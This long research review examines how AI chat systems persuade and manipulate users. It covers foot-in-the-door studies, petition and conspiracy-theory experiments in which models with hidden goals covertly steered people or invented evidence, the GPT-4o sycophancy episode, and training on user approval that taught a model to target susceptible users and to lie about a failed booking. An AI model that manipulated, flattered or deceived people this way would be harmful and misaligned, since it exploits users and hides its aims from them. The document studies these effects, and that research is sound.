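*Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a meta-analysis from 1984, put the technique's average effect at r = 0.17 and called it small "even under optimal conditions". Other meta-analyses have reported averages of about 0.15 to 0.17. Textbooks, however, often present the technique at its best. W. W. Norton's gives the 76% and the 17% from the experiment with the signs, and Macmillan's says the technique often doubles or even triples the share of people who agree to the larger request.

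Here r is a correlation between receiving the small request first and agreeing to the large one. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the small request makes no difference. For two groups of equal size, it can be calculated from the share who agree in each:

r = (p₁ − p₂) / (2 × √(m × (1 − m)))

In this formula, p₁ is the share who agree after a small request, p₂ is the share who agree without one, and m is the average of the two. If m is about half, the denominator is about 1, so r is roughly the difference between p₁ and p₂. An r of 0.17 then means about 58 or 59 people in 100 agree after a small request, compared with 41 or 42 without one. If only 10% would normally agree, the same r corresponds to about 23% agreeing after a small request. If only 5% would, it corresponds to about 15%.

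An effect of this size can therefore double or triple agreement, as the textbook says, but only for requests that most people refuse. The best result from the 1966 sign experiment has an r of about 0.59, more than three times the later average. Squaring that average shows that receiving the small request accounts for less than 3% of the variation in whether people agree to the large one.

The results behind this average also vary widely. In *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (1983), Arthur Beaman and colleagues found that nearly half of the studies they pooled showed no effect or an effect in the wrong direction. Some of this variation is to be expected from small experiments on a small effect, but some probably reflects real differences in how the requests were made.

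*Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* reports that the technique needs a cause that benefits others, and that its effect depends on whether people receive an incentive for the first request. The role of incentives fits self-perception, since someone paid to sign a petition can attribute signing to the money. The need for a good cause may limit what a chat system can do with the technique. It should be easier to move someone from signing a petition against cruelty to making a donation than to use a similar sequence of requests to sell them something.

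In a newer meta-analysis, Ferguson and colleagues estimated a somewhat larger average effect of 0.44 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.59. They included only foot-in-the-door studies with requests to help others. Their estimate corresponds to an r of about 0.21, or a rise from 10% to about 27% in the earlier example.

Real campaigns have used the same idea. Patricia Pliner and colleagues (1974) asked people in a Toronto suburb to wear a lapel pin for a cancer charity, which nearly doubled the number who then gave money. In *Walking the Walk?* (2018), Mia Costa, Brian Schaffner and Alicia Prevost reported that asking young people to pledge to vote raised turnout by 3.7 percentage points. That increase is useful to a campaign but far too small to predict whether a particular person will vote.

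### When a first "yes" makes a second less likely

Burger (1999) argued in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* that a small request sets off several processes at once. Self-perception and commitment make people more likely to agree to the next request, but people who feel pushed may resist to protect their freedom to choose, which psychologists call reactance. On this view, the foot-in-the-door technique fails or backfires when the processes that favour refusal are stronger.

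*When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No* (Guadagno, Asher and colleagues, 2001) cites earlier evidence that people may resist a second request that comes too soon. In *When Compliance Backfires* (1999), Tanya Chartrand, Susan Pinckert and Jerry Burger found that people who received a larger request from the same person immediately after a small one were less likely to agree than people who received only the larger one. The 1984 meta-analysis found no overall relationship between delay and the size of the effect. The two results are compatible if a short delay is a problem mainly when the same person asks twice.

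A chat system usually does ask twice, often within minutes. The tenant might see the connection between "do you think people should speak up?" and "then tell your landlord tonight", and resent it. But a system with saved memory can wait until next week to bring up her answer and ask for the act. Any chat system can also make the act sound like her own idea, which should provoke less resistance than an open request.

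People who care a lot about being consistent are more susceptible, as Guadagno and colleagues note. In *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, Burger and Guadagno (2003) asked students to sign a letter to the president supporting aid for homeless people, then telephoned them a few days later about a food drive. The students who showed the usual effect were those with a clear and stable picture of themselves. One might have expected the opposite, because people who are unsure who they are have the most to learn from their own behaviour. Perhaps people need an existing self-concept to relate a single act to. If so, the guesses in the first step could matter because they make a vague self-concept more definite, but nobody seems to have tested this.

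A good deed can also make people feel they have done enough, an effect called moral licensing. It predicts the opposite of the foot-in-the-door effect. A tenant who has just described how brave she was at school might feel no need to prove it tonight. The evidence for licensing is not strong either. Ferguson and colleagues describe several well-known results that later teams couldn't reproduce, and in one large replication across many laboratories the effect was less than a fifth of its original size.

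In one set of studies in their review, which is directly relevant to the first two steps, participants wrote about themselves as having moral traits, such as being fair or generous. Sachdeva and colleagues (2009) found that this made people give less to charity afterwards, while Aquino and colleagues (2009) found that the same task made people more helpful. Blanken and colleagues (2014) found no effect.

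Daniel Effron and Paul Conway have proposed that such contradictions arise because people stay consistent when a task makes them think about their values and identity, but allow themselves a lapse when it makes them think about a particular good deed. If so, a chat system would do better to move quickly from "you defended that boy" to "you're someone who defends people". But when Ferguson and colleagues pooled 217 results from studies with a positive first act, they found reliable consistency only in the foot-in-the-door studies, where people did something small when someone asked. Thinking or writing about one's good qualities doesn't reliably have the same effect. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that no current theory readily explains this pattern.

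### The petition trial

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with British adults, which are the closest test of a chat system using these methods. The first had 8,000 participants in September 2025, and the second had 9,950 in March 2026. Some people took part in both. The main outcome was whether participants signed a real petition from a campaigning organisation, on subjects such as protecting trees, ending the close confinement of pigs, and letting asylum seekers work.

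Participants first rated how much they supported a petition and the organisation behind it, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then texted with an AI model for about seven minutes on average. For most, the model had hidden instructions to get them to sign the petition without revealing this aim. About a fifth were in a control group and discussed something neutral with a model, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. Some participants may have guessed the model's aim, since they had rated the petition just before the model started talking about it.

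Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone, including the control group, whether they wanted to sign. Those who said yes went to a separate page, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation and pressed a button. They could stop at any point, and only people who finished counted as having signed. This matters because people often agree to things and don't do them. A meta-analysis announced by the University at Buffalo in 2012 looked at the door-in-the-face tactic, in which a request that is too large comes before a reasonable one. The tactic made people more likely to agree to the reasonable request, but had no statistically significant effect on whether they then did it.

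In the first experiment, the models mostly gave information about the petition or the organisation, or followed one of 200 randomly generated persuasion instructions. People who talked to them were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than the control group, and gave the organisation about 8p more of their bonus payment. As a test of effort, people could also raise money by clicking a button up to 100 times. Those who had talked to a persuading model clicked 2.3 times more on average, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was left out.

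The second experiment compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people assigned to each and 2,000 in the control group:

- *Identity labelling*: make signing fit the participant's picture of themselves as someone who acts.
- *Commitment escalation*: work up to a pledge, so that signing is the consistent thing to do.
- *Implementation intentions*: help the participant plan when, where and how to act.
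- *Emotional activation*: use vivid images and injustice to arouse sympathy and anger.
- *Anticipated regret*: ask the participant to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing.
- *Facts about the issue*: make an evidence-based case for the cause.
- *Facts about impact*: show what an individual's action would achieve.
- *All combined*: choose freely among all of these during the conversation.

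Two of these strategies correspond to parts of the sequence. A model using identity labelling might tell someone who dislikes cruelty to animals that they are a person who doesn't look away. With commitment escalation, it might ask whether they think animals deserve decent treatment, then whether they would be willing to do something about it, and finally whether they will sign the petition. Unlike in the classic foot-in-the-door technique, the early steps are statements, and signing is the first real act. The identity strategy draws partly on the "be a voter" surveys, which changed only a word, whereas the models could repeat the label over several minutes.

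All eight strategies worked. On average they made people 19.7 points more likely to sign. The published figures for particular strategies are:

| Strategy | Increase in signing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All combined | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

Identity labelling ranked below commitment escalation and above facts about the issue, so its effect was between 16.2 and 20.6 points. The average for all eight strategies implies that the four missing from the table, including identity labelling, averaged about 19 points.

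These numbers aren't comparable to the foot-in-the-door results. In a foot-in-the-door experiment, both groups hear the same large request, but only one group has heard a smaller one first. The 20.6-point figure comes from comparing a persuasive conversation about a petition with a conversation about something else. It includes the effects of people learning what the petition is for, having it in mind, and spending several minutes with a program urging them to sign. Giving facts about the issue produced 16.2 points, so a better estimate of what the ladder of commitments adds is the 4.4-point difference. With about 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is roughly four points in either direction, so the true benefit could be close to zero or about twice as large.

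### Changing minds and getting signatures

The trial also measured whether the conversations changed people's opinions of the petition. The versions that changed opinions more did not reliably produce more signatures. In the first experiment, which combined five models with three types of instruction, the correlation between the two effects across the 15 combinations was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differed reliably from zero.

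The mismatch was clearest for giving facts about the issue, which in the second experiment was among the best ways to change opinions and the worst way to get signatures. Opinions moved more where participants said they had learned more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. But the correlations between reported learning and signing were slightly negative and not statistically significant. Some strategies produced no significant change in opinion, although all of them increased signing.

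These correlations compare versions of the conversation, so they don't show that opinions are irrelevant to what an individual does. People obviously sign petitions more often when they agree with them. The correlations are also imprecise. With 15 combinations, the data are compatible with a true correlation of around 0.5 in either direction, and with eight strategies the range is wider still. The strategies also produced such similar numbers of signatures that there was little variation to correlate with anything. The researchers are right that a study of attitudes can't be assumed to predict behaviour, but these results don't establish that the two are unrelated.

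Part of the explanation is that opinions and signing changed mainly in different people. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers compared people who had already supported the petition (in the first experiment, those who gave it a 6 or 7) with everyone else. Signing increased mainly among existing supporters, while opinions moved mainly among the rest. Someone who moves from 2 to 4 on the scale adds to the effect on opinions but still has no reason to sign. Someone who starts at 7 can't move any higher but may have needed a push to sign. The researchers checked whether the scale's upper limit had produced this pattern and concluded that it hadn't.

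Political scientists similarly distinguish between persuading people and mobilising them. A canvasser who wants to win over opponents needs good arguments, but one who wants supporters to turn out may do better to ask how they plan to get to the polling station. The third and fourth steps of the sequence seem closer to mobilising. The tenant already believed that people should stand up for themselves, so the system only had to connect that belief to an act.

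This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that a chat system can't easily use a few questions to make people act on a view they reject. But most people agree with many general principles, including some that conflict. The tenant also believes that people should keep their agreements, and a system that asked about that first could have used her answer to get her to pay the rent. In the trial, the act was closely related to the principle, since signing a petition to protect trees is a sensible thing to do if you support it. Withholding rent follows much less directly from "people should speak up".

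### Is it the biggest trick?

The trial gives little support for the reader's guess that this sequence might be the biggest manipulation trick there is. The best and worst strategies were only 7.5 points apart, and commitment escalation did no better than planning when and how to act, which requires no special view of oneself. A statistical test did show that the eight strategies weren't all equally effective, but the researchers suggest that the choice of technique matters less than getting people to take part in the conversation.

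Combining the strategies gave the best result, but this doesn't show that a sequence works better, because the instruction let the model use any of the techniques, or none, in any order. When asked afterwards how strongly they had experienced each technique, participants who had talked to the combined version gave high ratings for nearly all of them. Such ratings are a poor guide to what a model did. In a later experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared professional fundraisers with an AI model told to use only facts about what a donation achieves. People still gave the model higher ratings than the fundraisers for identity labelling and commitment escalation, perhaps because people who feel convinced tend to give high ratings to everything.

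In the same experiment, a model increased donations without asking people about their identity. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the model gave about 21p more than a control group, while those who had talked to a fundraiser gave about 7p more. Questions about commitment and identity may raise donations just as much, but if they were exceptionally powerful, they should have outperformed plain information more clearly with the petitions.

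Influence from other people can also be stronger than the foot-in-the-door effect. Rod Bond (2005) pooled 125 experiments based on Solomon Asch's studies, in which people judge the length of lines after hearing a group give the wrong answer. The average effect was 0.89 standard deviations, compared with about 0.35 for a foot-in-the-door effect of r = 0.17. The comparison is rough, because judging lines aloud in a group is very different from granting a favour, but it still makes it hard to call the foot-in-the-door effect the biggest.

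None of this rules out a larger effect in a long relationship with a chat system. The petition conversations took seven minutes, and the model knew almost nothing about the participant at the start. The July user's vow and rituals came in a much longer conversation. Under self-perception theory, they are better evidence of character than a casual "yes" because they take more effort. A person might also return to the same identity with a chat system every day for months.

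In the only follow-up of a donation, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that a short conversation has such lasting effects. They gave participants a new chance to donate about four and a half months later and could no longer detect any effect of having talked to the model or to a fundraiser. If donating had taught people to see themselves as generous, we would expect at least some difference. But the model had talked about what donations achieve and hadn't tried to change how people saw themselves, so this result doesn't settle whether a new self-concept would last longer.

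The trials also did not test much of what makes the sequence worrying. No strategy included an instruction to ask about childhood or any other old memory. Nobody varied the order of the steps, or compared them with asking for the act at the beginning. The acts were also minor. Participants were being paid for their time, and signing took a minute, required an email address and led to some unwanted messages from a charity. They could unsubscribe the next day, whereas a tenant who withholds her rent may not be able to undo the consequences.

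## How far conversations with AI move people

The petition trial measured signatures, but most experiments on persuasive AI measure opinions. People rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a model that argues for or against it, and then rate their agreement again. Researchers compare the change in their ratings with the change among people who chatted about something else. The results show how much an ordinary persuasive conversation shifts opinions, and whether psychological techniques shift them more than plain argument does.

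### Facts and techniques

In the *Science* study that found so little benefit from personalisation, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues. They gave each model one of eight instructions at random. Models given the simplest instruction, only to be as persuasive as they could, moved people by 8.3 points on average. The most effective instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, or 27% more.

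Several of the other strategies came from psychology. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which worked in door-to-door campaigns in the United States, involves exchanging personal stories. Both did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. They resemble the first half of the sequence, because they start from what a person cares about or has lived through. But a model may be bad at them, since it has no stories of its own.

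The researchers also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. The AI tended to persuade more under instructions that produced more of these claims, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. The correlation was 0.76, but its interval is wide (0.05 to 0.99) because there were only eight instructions. Across all the conditions in the study, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness.

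Later training mattered more than the size of the model. The researchers predicted that a model trained with ten times the computing power would move people 1.6 points more, whereas two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The more persuasive version also made more inaccurate claims. The researchers estimated that one conversation with an early 2025 model that had every advantage they tested would move people by 15.9 points on average, and people who disagreed at the start by 26.5 points, but that nearly 30% of the model's claims would be inaccurate.

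### AI against expert persuaders

The fundraising experiment described earlier was the last of four in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders. The other three measured opinions on British policy. The strongest human opponents were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people, compared with a neutral chat.

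| Persuader | Average change, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points (interval 3.1 to 6.1). Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. Changing sides can involve only a small shift in opinion, since someone who goes from 45 to 55 on the scale is counted.

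In the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that showed them the AI's instructions and what the AI would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could easily be chance.

The gap between the AI and the coached debaters closed when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length. The estimated difference was then 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Normally the AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. With these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

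The simplest explanation is that the AI usually wins because it gives people more information, and participants' ratings support this. Participants rated the slower AI nearly 12 points lower out of 100 on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned from it. Ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by little more than half as much. If the AI's main advantage were its warmth, one would expect those ratings to fall more.

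But the number of claims can't fully explain how much people were persuaded. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more claims, about four and a half per conversation instead of three, without clearly persuading people more. The slower AI made about 12 and was only as persuasive as the debaters. The debaters must have persuaded people more with each claim, or done something else that counting claims doesn't measure.

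*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested the role of information more directly by taking it away. Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4, which argued against it. The usual version lowered their belief by 10.9 points out of 100. A version told to persuade without evidence or reasoning relied much more on stories, metaphors and appeals to empathy, and lowered belief by only 3.8 points. Some of that smaller drop might have happened anyway, since belief fell by 1.4 points in a second experiment among people who had talked about something unrelated.

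A third version gave shorter replies, with half as many words and a third fewer claims. There was no sign that it persuaded people less, though the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate loss. The result suggests that relevance matters as well as quantity. A model that makes 37 claims may do well mainly because one of them is likely to address the listener's particular doubt.

These findings best support the explanation that AI changes opinions by giving people information. This explanation doesn't hold for getting people to act, since facts about the issue produced the fewest signatures in the petition trial.

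It also leaves open whether people weigh the information or are merely impressed by it. In the experiments with the debaters, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (r = 0.05), and few people can check 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes.

### Conspiracy theories, for and against

If people can't tell good information from bad, an AI should be able to mislead them about as easily as it informs them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model was randomly assigned to argue for or against it.

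The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which researchers had removed nearly all the safeguards. It raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary GPT-4o, used in the second experiment, promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and almost as effectively, raising belief by 11.9 points when it argued for them and lowering it by 12.9 when it argued against them. On average, arguing against the theories was not clearly more persuasive than arguing for them.

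These effects are all larger than one standard deviation, which would be very large in most of psychology. But the participants had all picked theories they were unsure about, so their first ratings clustered near the middle of the scale, with a standard deviation of only about 11 points. Dividing by such a small number makes an ordinary change look large.

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11 points when arguing against the theory, but now raised it by only 4.6 points when arguing for it. It failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. Often it began to set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points in those conversations.

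When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as usual. It could mislead people by choosing true but suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which was also a weakness of the tenant's conversation.

Newer models differed widely in the fourth experiment, which allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite being instructed to argue for it, so belief fell by 14 points.

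Before participants left, the researchers told them that the model had misled them and used another AI conversation to rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. This is reassuring about deliberate lies that someone exposes straight away, but less so about the July user, because ChatGPT explained away his doubts and nobody else was in the conversation.

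Belief also affected behaviour less than one might fear. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory and reported how likely they would be to share it. After a model had argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. The three models that successfully promoted theories raised that share by only four to nine points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say publicly than about what they privately find plausible, though these were mock posts that nobody published.

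### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a subject. Joshua Kalla, one of the two researchers behind the deep canvassing experiments, tested something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second and third used an unmodified chatbot, and the third then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

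Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, hidden persuasion produced a change of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a change of 21. Canvassers moved attitudes toward unauthorised immigrants by 0.08 standard deviations in a few minutes, more than twice the effect of the hidden persuasion.

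The tenfold difference probably arose because the single conversation kept people on the subject long enough to hear a case. The conversation's openness about its aim is unlikely to explain the difference. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds had no detectable effect, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing the aim made the chatbot less persuasive.

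The hidden chatbot had to wait for a chance to bring up economic policy, which it rarely got when someone wanted help with recipes or spreadsheets. The figure of 0.034 is therefore an estimate of such a chatbot's effect across all its users, not its effect on someone who heard the arguments every day. Many of those users presumably heard few arguments or none. Timing may also explain some of the difference. If the participants answered the final questions soon after the open conversation, its effect was still fresh, whereas an argument from the second week had had time to fade.

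Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that political campaigns and intelligence agencies already have access to very persuasive AI, but that there is no evidence of it working outside experiments. This argument is weaker than Kalla's, since influence in private conversations would be hard to see from outside. Together, though, the two arguments are a good reason not to treat a 13-point effect in a paid study as a forecast of chat systems' effect on the public.

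Kalla's result applies less to long, intimate conversations. Users of companion apps talk about their own lives all the time, so a system that tries to change how they see themselves has many chances to do so. The hidden chatbot also argued against what people thought, whereas the four-step sequence starts from something they already believe and links an action to it. Finally, Kalla measured opinions of a policy, and a chatbot could leave those unchanged while still changing how someone sees themselves or what they do about their landlord.

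*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) comes closer to that kind of use. Its participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and some were assigned personal topics. Before they began, they reported whether they would choose an AI or a human to talk to about personal issues. The paper concludes that emotional support from AI shifts people's preferences even when they haven't chosen to receive it. A chatbot would have more chances to influence someone who preferred to confide in it, but ChatGPT wasn't trying to persuade these participants of anything. Nobody appears to have combined weeks of intimate conversation with a deliberate attempt to persuade.

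### How long the effects last

The effect of a single conversation lasts more than a day, but most of it fades within months. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's influence on moral judgements lasted at least two weeks. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

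David Rand, a senior author on that study, told the news agency AFP that around half of the effect remained, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). He said that about a third remained after a month in the United States, where a related study had tried to change votes in the 2024 presidential election. Chatbots had initially moved Donald Trump's supporters towards Kamala Harris by almost four points out of 100, compared with up to ten points among opposition supporters in Canada and Poland.

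The longest follow-up was in the experiments with the debaters. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 people rated the same policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers hadn't originally planned this follow-up, but that probably doesn't explain so large a decline.

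Changes in belief about conspiracy theories may last longer. In an earlier experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, people still believed a conspiracy theory less two months after talking to an AI that argued against it. A person who learns a decisive fact about one event may have no reason to change their mind back, whereas someone whose opinion on taxes has shifted will keep hearing arguments from the other side.

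A chat system can also return to a subject before the effect of the last conversation has gone. Suppose that each conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40% of the change survives for a month. With one conversation a month, the total just after each conversation would level off at 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first. They probably wouldn't if the system relied on facts, because it would run out of new ones. Appeals to identity might keep working for longer, but they could also become tiresome. The published experiments don't show which is more likely.

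### Small averages and rare large changes

A small average change can include large changes in a few people. An average change of one point can mean that everyone moved by one point, or that two people in 100 moved by 50 points and the other 98 didn't move at all.

In the first conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues found that 7% of the people who heard arguments for a theory moved at least 40 points towards it, while 16% of those who heard arguments against a theory moved at least 40 points away from it. One participant in the second experiment began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant became 99% confident and started talking about standing up to people in power. After the correction, the participant's confidence was 10%.

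In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, an AI argued with 324 people against a theory each of them believed, and 75 came to disbelieve it. So did 3 of 197 believers whose conversation was about something unrelated. Some large changes are therefore only noise in how people use a scale, but most of the changes after the AI's arguments were real.

Some people are also easier to move than others. Across their four experiments, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more moved further in either direction, while people who used AI often moved less. They estimated that hearing one side rather than the other made a difference of about 17 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39 points for the most movable quarter.

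Even the largest of these changes is much smaller than what happened to the July user. An experiment the size of Kalla's would almost certainly miss a case like his. Lopez's upper estimate works out to about one such case per 20,000 daily ChatGPT users. At that rate, an experiment would need about 60,000 people using the chatbot to have a 95% chance of including one. If that person's attitudes moved by three standard deviations, the average for all 60,000 would rise by 0.00005 standard deviations.

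## Why a chat system would do this, and what restrains it

If a chat system talks the tenant into withholding her rent, someone may have instructed it to. But this could also happen without anyone wanting it. The developer may have trained the system on people's approval, the company may profit from long conversations, or the tenant may have asked for a character who talks this way. A system might also have aims of its own. One transcript rarely settles the matter, because any of these sources could produce the same sentences. An investigator would need other evidence:

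| Possible source | How it could lead to the advice about the rent | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| An operator's instruction | A campaign group wants recruits for a rent strike | The hidden prompt itself, and milder advice once someone removes it |
| Training on approval | People gave higher ratings to replies that called them brave | A version of the model from before that training does it less |
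| Design for engagement | The company earns more if she keeps coming back | Company records of what it tried and kept, and requests that lead back to the app |
| Continuing a role-play | She asked for a wise guide, and guides in stories send people on quests | The advice changes with the character and stops when she drops the story |
| A goal of the system's own | The system steers towards some result in the world | The same push with different users, characters and instructions, even when it costs approval |

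Several causes can also combine. For example, training on approval might make a system quick to adopt a flattering character, and an operator might then choose that character because it keeps people talking.

### An operator's instruction

Researchers can test this source most directly, because they can write the instruction themselves. In Google DeepMind's nine studies, Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro one of two kinds of hidden instruction. Both set a covert goal, such as winning the participant over to a policy, an investment fund or a food supplement. One kind also told the model to use particular manipulative cues, while the other forbade it to deceive people or invent information. The control group read cards that favoured one side.

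The researchers looked for eight cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, maligning other people, false promises and false urgency. In the conversations about policy, 30.3% of replies contained at least one cue when the researchers told the model to use them, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only the goal. The model therefore sometimes used manipulation to pursue a goal without being told to. But it had a covert goal in every conversation, so 8.8% isn't the rate at which it manipulates people who simply want help.

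The instruction to manipulate helped more with some subjects than with others. On policy, both versions changed people's views more than the cards did and got more people to agree to sign a petition, with no significant difference between the two. On investments, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening a view people already leaned towards, but no better at reversing one or at getting people to stake a bonus. It had a clearer advantage on supplements, where it reversed more preferences than the cards or the other version. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so nobody knows whether the model used more cues where they seemed to help.

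Some cues may even be counterproductive. People were less likely to change their beliefs or behaviour in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs in those where the model maligned others. These are correlations, and a model may use guilt because someone is already resisting. The list of eight cues also leaves out flattering guesses about a person and appeals to old memories, so a model could take the tenant through the first three steps of the sequence without using any cue on the list.

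A smaller experiment also found that a hidden goal was enough. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary decisions about either purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product that didn't exist or blaming oneself for a conflict. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three assistants. The first tried to help, the second had a hidden goal of steering them towards a harmful option, and the third had such a goal plus a set of psychological tactics.

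In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases after talking to the helpful assistant, 42.3% with the hidden aim alone, and 41.5% with the tactics added. For purchases, the rate was about 60% with either manipulative assistant. The paper gives two figures for the helpful one, 28.3% in its results and 35.8% in its abstract, but the gap is large with either figure. With about 39 people for each combination of assistant and topic, the study could have missed a moderate added effect from the tactics.

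The tactics did make people more suspicious in conversations about purchases. Without prompting, 28.9% of those who talked to the assistant with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose assistant had only the hidden aim and none of those who talked to the helpful assistant. In the emotional conversations, fewer than 10% mentioned such signs with any assistant. Most people rated all three assistants as helpful.

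An operator who wants the tenant to act would therefore not need to know about the four steps, because stating the goal in the hidden prompt would probably be enough. An auditor who searched that prompt for manipulative techniques would find none.

### Training on people's approval

The July user was talking to ordinary ChatGPT, with no outside business giving it instructions, so its habits must have come partly from training. Developers have a model write replies to many prompts, then score the replies and adjust the model to make high-scoring kinds of replies more likely. The scores can reflect accuracy and safety, but when they also reflect how much people like a reply, they can reward sycophancy, even if nobody at the company wants that.

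This seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, which reached all users on 25 April, made ChatGPT flatter people, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Its longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, combined with other changes, had probably weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. Saved memory sometimes made the problem worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did.

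OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before launching the update. A small number of users tried it and liked it, unsurprisingly, since it flattered them more. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because the users had responded well.

Fortune (2025) reported a hacker's unverified claim that ChatGPT's hidden system prompt had contributed to the flattery. OpenAI reduced the problem by changing that prompt before it restored the old model, but this doesn't show that the prompt had caused it, because an instruction can also restrain a habit that came from training. The withdrawn update can't explain the July conversation, which began two months later, but other versions of GPT-4o were also trained in ways that rewarded replies people liked.

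Training on approval can also teach a model to treat some people differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but a few preferred encouragement to give in. Even when these few made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged only them, while still giving everyone else suitable advice. In the main version, the background hinted that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model could still pick them out without that hint.

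The model learned to identify susceptible people without being told to, because the same reply got a good rating from one kind of user and a bad rating from another. A chat system could likewise learn to use the tenant's remarks about herself to choose replies that someone like her would welcome.

The researchers tried to prevent such behaviour, with only partial success. In another setting, a booking tool failed and the model learned to tell users that it had booked their trip. The researchers then removed from the training data the conversations that a second model judged harmful. The lying stopped, but the model learned to talk people out of the trip instead.

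The experiment used simulated users in settings the researchers had chosen because they expected trouble. It is good evidence that training on approval can produce targeting, but not that any company's chat system has learned to do it.

### Keeping people in the conversation

Many companion apps make money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, so they benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these apps do when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations on each of six popular apps, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and then said goodbye.

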